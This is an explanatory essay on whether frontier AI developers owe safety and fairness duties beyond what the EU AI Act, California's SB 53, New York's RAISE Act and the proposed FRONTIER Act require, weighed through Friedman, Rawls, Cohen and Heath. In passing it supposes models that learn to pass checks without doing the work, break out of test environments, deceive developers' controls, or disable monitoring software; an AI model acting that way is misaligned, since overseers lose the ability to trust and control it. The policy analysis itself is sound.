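# Whether AI developers' discretionary safety choices fall under safety norms

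## What the law decides and what it leaves to AI developers

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, make many decisions that affect how much harm a model could do. Legislators have settled a few of these and left the rest to developers, including how long to test a model before releasing it to the public. Two developers with models of similar ability could both obey every AI law that applies to them, even if one tests its model for three days and the other for thirty. Has the developer that tests for only three days done anything wrong?

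One possible answer is that it hasn't, because no law required a longer test. Another is that it depends on whether three days was enough to find serious faults, whether the company had told the public it would take longer, and perhaps whether a rival was about to release first. Those facts matter only if some standard beyond the AI statutes applies to the choice. People disagree about whether one does and where it would come from.

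### Choices, norms and laws

A *discretionary safety choice* is a decision that affects the risk an AI system poses and that no specific legal rule settles. An example is how long to test a system when no statute sets the length. *Legal compliance* means doing what the specific statutes and regulations on AI require. The set of discretionary choices changes as legislatures act. Once a law requires developers to publish a report on testing, publishing it is a matter of compliance, but how much they test may still be up to them.

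A *safety norm* is a standard of conduct meant to limit harm, whether or not a law enforces it. One example is checking a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A *fairness norm* is a standard for how developers, users and the public share risks, burdens and benefits. For example, a developer that tests a model for three days instead of thirty loses less revenue and makes its customers wait less, but it shifts some of the risk onto people who may never use the model and had no say in the decision.

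Legislatures pass laws and usually set penalties for breaking them, but a norm can exist without a legislature or a penalty. Unlike a promise, which binds the company that made it, a norm applies even to companies that promised nothing. A norm also differs from common practice, which is only what companies actually do. If every developer tested for three days, that would be common practice, but three days could still be too short.

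Voluntary practices sometimes become law. When California's legislature passed SB 53, its frontier AI statute, it found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was too sparse or too inconsistent. These frameworks are published policies on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The statute made them mandatory for the largest companies. The findings appear at the start of the statute, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

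### Where the choices arise

Development begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict data. The developer chooses the data, the model's size and the start date, and decides which safeguards must be ready by then. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer rewards the model for the results of its actions, such as writing code that passes a set of checks. Someone must choose what to reward, and a poor choice can teach the model to pass the checks without doing the work. Much of this training, and much of the testing, takes place in computer environments that the developer tries to seal off from the outside world, and the developer decides how tightly to seal them. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find faults before others do. The developer allots it time, staff, computing power and access to the model.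 The developer then releases the model to customers or the public, all at once or in steps. Its own staff may have been using the model for months by then, so some of the risk comes before release.

### The EU AI Act

European law comes closest to regulating the quality of testing. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

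Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

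The Act sets no minimum number of days or minimum budget for "state of the art" evaluations, though a voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail on testing. If the evaluations that specialists regard as current take two weeks to run properly, the Commission could argue that three days fell short of Article 55, and the developer in the opening example would have been wrong to think itself compliant. If a good team can run those evaluations in three days, that argument fails.

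The law regulates training more lightly. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before the training run ends. It does not need permission to continue. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. That exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from development.

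### California

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

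The statute requires a developer to have an approach to testing but lets the developer decide what that approach is. A framework that provides for three days of tests meets the duty to publish as well as one that provides for thirty. However, the state can enforce a developer's own framework, so a company that published a framework providing for thirty days of tests and then tested for three would be in breach.

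The framework also has to cover only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fault that harms users one at a time falls outside the definition, however many users it harms.

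A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report can form part of a system card, the document on tests, risks and safeguards that developers already tend to publish with a model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Frontier developers below the revenue line need only give a website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. If the three-day developer had revenue of $400 million, SB 53 would not require it to tell the public that it had tested the model.

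The law does not require a transparency report when a developer uses a model internally or makes it available to outsiders mainly for evaluation, because neither counts as deployment. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer would often not have to report that a model broke out of a test environment and damaged another company's computers. The developer would have to report it if the damage reached the catastrophic scale, or if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls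 in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Violations of SB 53 by large developers carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. A separate California law that touches pretraining also imposes a duty to disclose. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the chaptered text of SB 53.

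### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its official table of sections, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its core closely follows California's law. The section on frameworks, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" matters such as standards and capability thresholds. That probably calls for a fuller document than California's law does with the word "approaches", though the developer still chooses the thresholds.

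New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mostly in supervision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's usual 15 days, and notes that the final text dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and cut the fines in the original proposal. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office and pay assessments that fund it. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The act also has a section on rulemaking authority, so the office may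 be able to add detail later.

### Congress

There is no federal equivalent. On 2 December 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The closest federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, whose lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

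Unlike either state law, the bill would set a standard for the outcome. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Independent organisations with a federal licence would use that standard to assess the largest developers, which are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months.

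The Secretary of Commerce could go further and suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. An official could therefore halt a training run, which SB 53 doesn't empower anyone to do. The bill also treats any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Its definitions and framework duties don't specify how long testing must last, but regulators would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and these could specify a length.

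CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, endorsed outside safety reviews. In September 2026 the company also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate, which neither the EU nor the two states have, would make release conditional on an evaluation.

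It is unclear how much of the July text will remain in the bill. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also set rules on disclosing and auditing recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

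The rewrite would also let more protective state laws stand. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on 29 November that the full text of the rewrite was not yet public. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

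### Seven choices under the three laws

The table shows what the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require for seven choices, and what they leave to the developer. The entries for SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe the duties of large developers.

| Choice | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | No approval or waiting period; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | Transparency report no later than release | Transparency report no later than release | The date, and whether to wait for more test results |
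| Length of testing | State-of-the-art evaluation and documented adversarial testing | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Public summary of risk assessments and results | The number of days, and when to stop |
| Testing staff and computing power | Documentation of how the provider carried out adversarial testing | No figure | No figure | The whole budget |
| Outside access | Testing may be internal or external; the Commission can demand access for its own evaluation | Framework covers use of third parties; report gives the extent of their involvement | Framework covers use of third parties; no audit | Who gets access, for how long, and to which version of the model |
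| Start of a training run | Notice to the Commission around the compute threshold | No notice or permission | Disclosure statement about the developer; no permission | When to start, and which safeguards must be ready |
| What is rewarded in training | Documentation of what the model is designed to optimise for | No specific rule | No specific rule | The rewards, and any checks on what they teach |
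| Isolation of test environments | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Framework covers security of weights and risks of internal use | Framework covers security of weights and risks of internal use | How far to cut test systems off, and who watches them |

The rows on training are the emptiest because all three laws attach most of their duties to a release or a document, and a decision about rewards can shape a model for months before either exists. On testing, the European entry differs in kind from the American ones because a European regulator can find an evaluation inadequate even if the developer described it honestly.

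Legislators in both states knew that disclosure would not be enough. SB 53's findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's amending bill for the RAISE Act contains the same sentence. As a finding, it creates no duty by itself. SB 53 does not define due care or penalize developers for failing to take it, so anyone who thinks the three-day developer owed more has to explain where the obligation comes from.

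There are five main answers. Some people hold that obeying the law is enough, so the three-day developer has done nothing wrong. Others think that safety and fairness norms cover choices the law permits, and that a test too short to find serious faults can therefore wrong the people it exposes to them. A narrower position is that developers are bound by what they have promised. On that view, it matters what this company had published about its testing. Others believe a developer owes restraint only when its rivals restrain themselves too, so the first company could fairly ask whether its competitors would accept the same delay. Some lawyers argue that general law, above all negligence law, already requires reasonable care in these choices, and a court would then decide whether three days was enough.

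## The view that obeying the law is enough

People who say that the developer that tested for three days did nothing wrong may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that nobody can fairly fault a company that obeys the law for how it makes the choices the law leaves open. The weak claim is that law should be the main way to make AI safe, so anyone who wants longer tests should take the case to a legislature. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can still think that this developer should have tested for longer.

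The best-known arguments for leaving such matters to the law come from the economist Milton Friedman and the philosopher John Rawls, and they predate the AI industry.

### Friedman's rules of the game

In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners, who generally want as much profit as possible. The executive may give his own money and time to any cause, but when he spends the company's money on a social goal, he is spending someone else's. One of Friedman's examples was an executive who reduces pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's interests justify. Shareholders pay for that through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman compared this to taxation, with an unelected executive acting as "legislator, executive and jurist" at once when he decides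 whom to tax, how much and for what purpose.

If twenty-seven more days of testing cost the developer more than it gains from them, the chief executive has in effect taxed shareholders and customers to pay for strangers' safety. Friedman thought governments should make such decisions, and he doubted that executives would make them well. An executive knows how to make and sell a product, but that doesn't make him an expert on inflation, and he can't work out how much of the burden his company should bear.

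Friedman's argument is compatible with some voluntary safety testing. He had no objection to spending that serves a company's long-run interest. A developer that tests for thirty days because a dangerous release would drive away customers is still pursuing profit. He also accepted that owners may set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. If a developer's owners founded it to build AI safely, its managers have a duty to them to do so.

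Friedman also held executives to more than the law. He wrote that they must follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". People who quote his slogan about profits often leave this out. His closing version is narrower and requires staying within "the rules of the game", which he explained as open and free competition "without deception or fraud". He didn't explain what counts as ethical custom or how a new industry acquires one. But if checking a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before release has become part of ethical custom, Friedman's broader rule requires the check even where no statute does.

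Friedman's comparison with taxation is weaker when the danger falls on outsiders. He defended markets by arguing that everyone who takes part benefits or can stay out. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a poorly tested model never took part. A developer that saves 27 days by exposing them to more risk has also imposed a burden on people who had no vote. Friedman accepted that some matters need a political decision because unanimous consent isn't feasible, and this looks like one of them. That is a good reason to pass a law on testing, but it doesn't follow that the company may impose whatever risk it likes until the law exists.

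### Rawls's division of labour

Rawls held that his principles of distributive justice apply to what he called the *basic structure* and not directly to the decisions of companies or individuals. The basic structure is a society's main political and social institutions, including its constitution, legal system and economy, and the way they fit together. One of his principles, the difference principle, allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A company needn't apply that principle when it sets salaries, because tax, inheritance and education laws implement it. As Hodgson (2012) summarises the position in *Why the Basic Structure?*, people can meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what is necessary to sustain it.

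Rawls argued that many separate fair bargains can add up to an unfair result. A few people may end up with most of the wealth even though nobody cheated. A single company can't foresee or correct that result, but a legislature can adjust the rules. Rawls compared such rules to the draft in professional basketball, which gives the weakest teams the first choice of new players. This keeps the teams evenly matched, so each can try to win every game without worrying about the balance of the league. For AI, this would mean that legislatures decide how developers, users and the public share risks and benefits, and developers then compete as hard as the rules allow.

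*The division of moral labour and the basic structure restriction* (2009) explains that philosophers call this a division of moral labour, in which institutions rather than individuals pursue certain values. G. A. Cohen replied that justice also applies to the choices people make within the rules. Even without this reply, Rawls's theory doesn't support the claim that people's only duty is to obey the law.

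Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, listed "natural duties" that people have whatever they have promised and whatever their institutions require. They include duties not to injure others, not to cause unnecessary suffering, and to help someone in danger when the risk and loss to oneself are not excessive. He wrote that never having promised not to be cruel is no excuse for cruelty. These duties hold between people regardless of their institutional relationships, so an executive who works for shareholders still has them.

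The division of labour therefore supports a claim about fairness norms much better than one about safety norms. A developer could plausibly let legislators decide how widely society shares the profits from AI, but it can't leave them the whole question of whether its product will injure someone. A defender of the strong claim could answer that a short test creates only a risk of injury, and that someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Legislatures have decided this for driving, through speed limits and vehicle standards, but not for most of the choices that AI developers face.

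Rawls also assumed that the necessary rules were already in force. People may pursue their own ends because they know that other parts of the system keep background conditions fair. A developer deciding what to reward in training can't rely on that, since neither the EU AI Act nor the two state laws limit that choice. Rawls thought that people have a duty to help establish just arrangements where they don't yet exist, if the burden on themselves isn't too great.

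### Elections, fair notice and vague duties

The most practical argument for relying on law is that elected bodies should decide how much risk a society accepts. Two engineers might agree that another week of testing would lower the chance of a serious failure by one in a thousand, yet disagree about whether that is worth the delay, and their expertise doesn't settle the question. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too much or too little risk, but they have no such power over a company's head of safety.

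This argument is strongest when a legislature has set a specific requirement. California's legislators left the length of testing open and counted partly on developers to take due care, so they never considered and approved three days of testing. A model released in San Francisco may also put people at risk in countries without an AI law, and those people did not elect the legislators in Sacramento or Washington.

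Companies also need fair notice, meaning they should be able to learn what is required before they act. A developer can plan around a statute that requires at least ten days of testing. If its only duty is to test "enough", it may learn what that meant only after an accident, when any test that missed the fault will look too short. This is a serious objection to fining a company under a standard it couldn't have known. It is a weaker objection to criticizing the company publicly or expecting it to think about obvious dangers. Statutes can also be vague, as Europe's "state of the art" requirement is.

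Vague duties also give power to whoever interprets them. If the norm is to "test responsibly", the developer is the first to decide what that means, and a large company can present its own routine as the standard for everyone else. A regulator or campaign group could stretch the same words to attack a company it dislikes. Precise rules limit both kinds of abuse. But abandoning the duty would leave the developer with even more discretion, because nobody could point to a standard it had failed to meet. Vagueness is therefore a reason to make duties more precise, whether in statutes or in professional standards.

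### Trump, Zuckerberg and Huang

Several prominent people opposed new restrictions on AI in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. On 14 September, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*). It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

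Trump argued that existing powers are sufficient and that further limits would help China, but he didn't say that a company may do anything the statutes permit. He claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, as the Associated Press reported in WHDH's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). By relying on his own judgement to stop potentially bad conduct, he treats the written rules as an incomplete guide to what companies should do. His position also gives developers little of the fair notice that makes law attractive, because they can't know in advance what he will object to.

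Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown the next day. He said companies already have reasons to be careful, since users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies face liability for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking rivals to wait, and he called this "clearly the right thing for people and for us". Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, also reported that Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators and described them as industry best practice.

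In the same post, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, took a similar position. He called safety an engineering issue rather than a legal one and saw less need for new regulation, but said companies should not release products they aren't confident are safe.

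Zuckerberg and Huang therefore both accept a duty that goes beyond the AI statutes, and neither they nor Amodei defended the view that obeying the law is enough. They disagree with Amodei about whether the industry needs a common pace or new rules. If legislators took Zuckerberg and Huang's advice, the law would settle fewer questions and the public would depend more on each company's sense of responsibility.

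### When the law is late

One objection to relying on law is that AI changes faster than legislation. New York's law is not yet in force and Congress has passed no equivalent, while developers keep training and releasing models. If a new training method creates a danger that no legislator has heard of, the strong claim implies that developers may ignore it until a statute addresses it.

Friedman anticipated the complaint that social problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who make this complaint have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get undemocratically what they couldn't win by democratic means. That reply is reasonable when voters have debated a proposal and rejected it, but much weaker when the danger is new and nobody has put the question to them. A company that tests for longer also leaves the decision with voters, since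 a legislature can later declare shorter tests acceptable. If the company instead publishes a dangerous model's weights, no later statute can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Legislators can shorten the delay by letting regulators update the rules. The FRONTIER Act would do this for safety frameworks, and the meaning of "state of the art" in the European law can change as testing improves. Such flexibility is useful, but even a quick regulator needs time to learn about a danger and respond.

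### When developers help to write the rules

Developers advise legislators and campaign for or against bills, so a company may defend a short test by pointing to a gap in the law that it asked for. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can also use safety practices themselves to influence regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between "mechanisms of avoidance", which reduce the burden of existing law, and "mechanisms of change", which help secure favourable law in the future. They count AI evaluations among the mechanisms of change because evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards and make the industry the technical authority on safety.

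Their examples include Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He wrote that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had urged the US government to help "nascent" evaluation practices mature. In a consultation on the EU AI Act, Google said that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies would make it hard to give direct access to datasets or to show that they met the draft's requirements.

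Yew and Judge don't claim that these technologies fail to protect people, and the companies' advice may have been right. If a legislature had written a ten-day test into law in 2024, it might have locked in a poor one. Lobbying is also a lawful part of democratic politics, and opponents can make their case too. Developers don't always ask for less law, either. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing rules in September 2026.

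The reply supports a company's right to lobby, but it doesn't show that obeying the law is enough. Someone who argues that testing is too immature for detailed rules is asking legislators to leave testing to specialists for now. That advice is reasonable only if the specialists keep testing carefully in the absence of rules. A developer can't use it to keep a requirement out of the statute and then treat its absence as permission to test less.

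### What only the developer knows

Suppose that during testing, the developer's staff find that the model sometimes disables the software that monitors it. They can't explain why, and no statute forbids the release. Even prompt, well-informed legislators free of industry influence could still have written no rule for this fault, because nobody knew about it before the tests. Private knowledge is therefore a harder problem for the strong claim than slow legislation or lobbying.

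It also removes much of Friedman's case against the executive's competence. The executive Friedman described knew his own business but had no special knowledge of inflation. Here the danger lies in the product, which the developer knows better than any official does. The developer may still be a poor judge of how much risk the public should accept, but it can tell that its test has revealed something serious and that more testing might explain it.

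The best reply is that legislators can require companies to share what they know. California's law partly does this, but a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, which leaves officials no time to act before release. Even under a perfect reporting rule, the company would have to decide what to do between finding a fault and hearing from a regulator. Rawls's duty not to injure others applies during that time. Friedman's ban on deception also applies if the company tells customers the model passed its tests.

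### Law as the main instrument

Developers have duties beyond obeying the law, and neither Friedman nor Rawls held otherwise. But none of the three objections refutes the claim that law should be the main instrument for governing their safety choices. A statute can impose the same delay on every competitor, which one careful company can't do, and it can settle Friedman's question about each company's proper share of the burden. It also gives the public a say in how much risk to accept. Slow legislation, lobbying and private knowledge are reasons to write better laws and to expect some care from developers where those laws don't apply.

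If Congress debated the matter and set a minimum of seven days of testing, a developer that tested for seven days and found nothing unusual could reasonably say it had done what the public asked. Whether this would protect it in court is a separate question. If the developer's staff found the monitoring fault on the seventh day, the minimum would no longer be a good reason to release the model on the eighth, because Congress set it without knowing about the fault.

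## The view that safety and fairness norms cover choices the law permits

Even if developers owe the public more than legal compliance, they might not owe anyone a longer test. People who think safety and fairness norms cover the length of a test have to explain why the norms apply to that choice but not to every other decision a company makes.

The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Joseph Heath offer different explanations. Cohen, who began with a question about salaries, argued from the effects that choices have on people's lives. Heath argues from the reason societies let companies compete for profit.

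### Cohen's argument from effects

Suppose a surgeon will work full-time only if she earns five times the average wage. Rawls's difference principle allows inequality that benefits the worst-off, so it seems to allow her pay, because she would treat fewer patients if she earned less. Cohen replied that the high pay is necessary only because she insists on it. If she believed in the difference principle herself, she could do the same work for less, leaving more money for the poor.

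Defenders of Rawls answered that the difference principle doesn't apply to her bargaining, because it governs the basic structure and not the choices people make within it. Cohen (1997) attacked that answer in *Where the Action Is*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of justice apply to major institutions because those institutions have deep effects on people's lives.
2. Choices that the law leaves open can have effects of comparable depth.
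3. If deep effects are the reason for applying the principles to institutions, they are just as good a reason for applying them to choices with comparable effects.
4. The principles therefore apply to those choices too.

Cohen took the claim about institutions from Rawls, who said he started with them because their effects are profound. To show that lawful choices can matter as much, Cohen pointed to the family. A country can give husbands and wives identical legal rights while custom still leaves wives with most of the housework and childcare. A girl raised with that custom may have fewer prospects than her brother, even though no law restricts her.

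The step from institutions to choices is the most disputed. A defender of Rawls could say that justice covers institutions for a reason other than the depth of their effects, for instance because the state can force people to obey the law. Cohen thought this reply led to a dilemma. If justice covers only coercive law, then the depth of an institution's effects was never the real reason for including it, and much of family life is excluded, although Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure. If justice does cover the family, it covers an institution that consists largely of how people choose to behave, and excluding other choices with similar effects becomes arbitrary.

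A stronger argument is Rawls's point that nobody can foresee the combined result of many separate bargains. This is true of the surgeon, who can't tell how her salary will affect the distribution of wealth, but it applies less well to a developer, because a developer can often foresee at least some of the harm a particular model might do.

### From salaries to a three-day test

Cohen wrote about pay and family life, not about AI or product testing. Applying his argument to the developer that tests for three days requires two more claims. The first is that danger, like income, can be shared unfairly. The second is that the length of a test can affect people as deeply as an institution does.

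The claim about depth is easier to defend for a large developer than for Cohen's surgeon. One surgeon's salary changes almost nothing, so Cohen's case depends on how thousands of talented people behave. A large developer can release a model to millions of people within days, and hospitals and public offices may build on it soon afterwards. If three days of testing miss a fault that helps attackers shut down hospital computers, the release could affect patients more than many statutes do. But if the model can do nothing that older models can't, the extra 27 days of testing might have made no difference. Cohen's argument therefore covers the length of a test only when a longer one could prevent something serious.

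The closest published argument about AI is Iason Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Gabriel, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, keeps Rawls's focus on the basic structure, unlike Cohen, and argues that AI has become part of it. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail or parole, governments to decide who gets welfare or public housing, and lenders to decide who gets a mortgage. These systems profoundly affect people's chances in life. They also influence whether inequalities grow so much over time that some people have to accept whatever terms the powerful offer.

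Gabriel infers that the people who develop and deploy such systems have a duty to test them beforehand and to explain their performance in non-technical language. The duty follows from Rawls's requirement that institutions be able to withstand public scrutiny, since citizens can't debate a system if nobody has measured how well it works. Gabriel adds that purely private goals can't justify using AI in these settings. A developer therefore couldn't justify releasing a benefits-assessment model early just because it wanted to beat a rival.

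Gabriel wants tests that give the public something to discuss, whereas red-teaming has a different purpose. By his argument, a three-day test would be too short if claimants couldn't learn from the results how often the model wrongly rejects people like them. He doesn't discuss release dates or red-team budgets, so this application extends his argument.

Gabriel is less certain about AI outside these major institutions, such as search engines and recommendation systems. They probably have profound effects too, but he finds it unclear whether Rawls's principles are meant to regulate what they do. He still thinks their developers have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not undermine them. The boundary is hard to draw for a general-purpose model, because its developer may release it as a chatbot and find a year later that a parole board is using it.

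*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers who appeal to Rawls's principles for the basic structure haven't shown what those principles require of an individual, and that Rawls was describing an ideal society, not offering rules for present conditions. Cohen's argument would extend the principles from institutions to individuals, but it does less to show how they apply in present conditions, where a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. Business ethicists also disagree about whether corporations belong to the basic structure, although *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020) argues that Rawls's theory may have more implications for business than some of them think.

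### Heath's market failures approach

Heath argues, without relying on a theory of the basic structure, that companies are morally permitted to pursue profit because competition tends to make the economy efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. He uses this to explain why people accept from companies behaviour they would dislike in a neighbour, such as trying to take away someone else's livelihood.

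Competition produces this benefit only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are buying and prices reflecting the harm that production does to third parties. Economists call a breakdown in these conditions a market failure. Much regulation exists to correct such failures, but regulators miss some of them and can't afford to police others. Heath's *market failures approach* holds that managers may compete hard but may not create market failures or profit from them, even where the law allows it. According to a review of Heath's 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, companies' resulting duties include minimising harm to outsiders, reducing the gap between what they and their customers know, not erecting barriers to new competitors, and not opposing regulation that would correct a market failure.

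Suppose, for example, that a developer would save $20 million by skipping the last 27 days of testing, and that those tests have a one in a hundred chance of preventing $5 billion of damage. Skipping them then adds $50 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer would bear $5 million of this through lost customers and legal claims, and outsiders would bear the other $45 million. On average, the developer would gain $15 million, while everyone together, including the developer, would lose $30 million. A manager who cared only about profit would skip the tests. Heath's approach forbids this because the profit comes from passing a cost to other people, not from a better or cheaper product.

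If the tests could prevent only $10 million of expected harm, they would cost more than they saved. The developer would then have no efficiency reason to run them, even if outsiders bore nearly all the remaining risk.

Hidden information creates a separate problem. A hospital that buys access to a model can't see how thoroughly the developer tested it, so the hospital may pay for a well-tested model and receive a poorly tested one. Careful developers then struggle to charge for the extra testing. Honest disclosure would largely solve this for the hospital, which could buy from someone else. It would do much less for patients whose records hackers steal with the model's help, since the patients aren't party to the sale. Disclosure laws such as California's therefore address hidden information better than harm to third parties.

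Heath's duty not to oppose corrective regulation also applies to lobbying. If a developer campaigned against a testing requirement it knew to be sound and then saved money by testing less, it would breach both this duty and the duty to minimise harm. It would have a defence if it honestly believed the requirement wouldn't work. Large developers can also misuse testing standards by supporting one too expensive for any smaller company to meet. Heath's ban on creating barriers to entry would count against that.

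These duties may extend beyond the chief executive. Mejia and Mass, reviewing Heath's 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*, note that he now applies the approach to any economic actor, not only professional managers. An investor who presses the company to release a model before testing is finished would then share the responsibility.

Critics doubt that efficiency can support a whole ethics of business. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. It also argues that, in real markets, the approach demands too much of companies if they aim for efficiency and too little if they don't. The AI market is far from perfectly competitive, with few leading developers, secret methods and enormous start-up costs. A developer that refused to benefit from any of these imperfections could hardly operate.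 Heath's approach is more persuasive as a limited ban on profiting from harm to outsiders and from customers' ignorance, and skipping the tests can involve both.

Efficiency also leaves out distribution, because an outcome can be efficient even if a few people receive nearly all the benefit. Blunden (2022), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, discusses Abraham Singer's complaint that Heath gives managers no duties based on equality. Blunden proposes adding such duties as long as meeting them doesn't make the economy less efficient. Judging whether a developer has shared risks fairly requires norms of this kind.

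### Three fairness norms

*People who bear a risk should share in the benefit or have a say in the decision.* Drivers endanger one another, but most of them also benefit from driving. A villager who has never used AI gains nothing from an early release, yet could lose electricity if attackers use the model against the power grid. The developer can't consult everyone on earth, but it doesn't have to decide alone. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly most things a human can. His *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes that developers seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for high-risk decisions as circumstances allow, and at a minimum involve people without a conflict of interest. Gabriel draws a stronger claim from the social scientist Langdon Winner, who held that citizens have a right to influence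 decisions about a technology whose impact is great enough.

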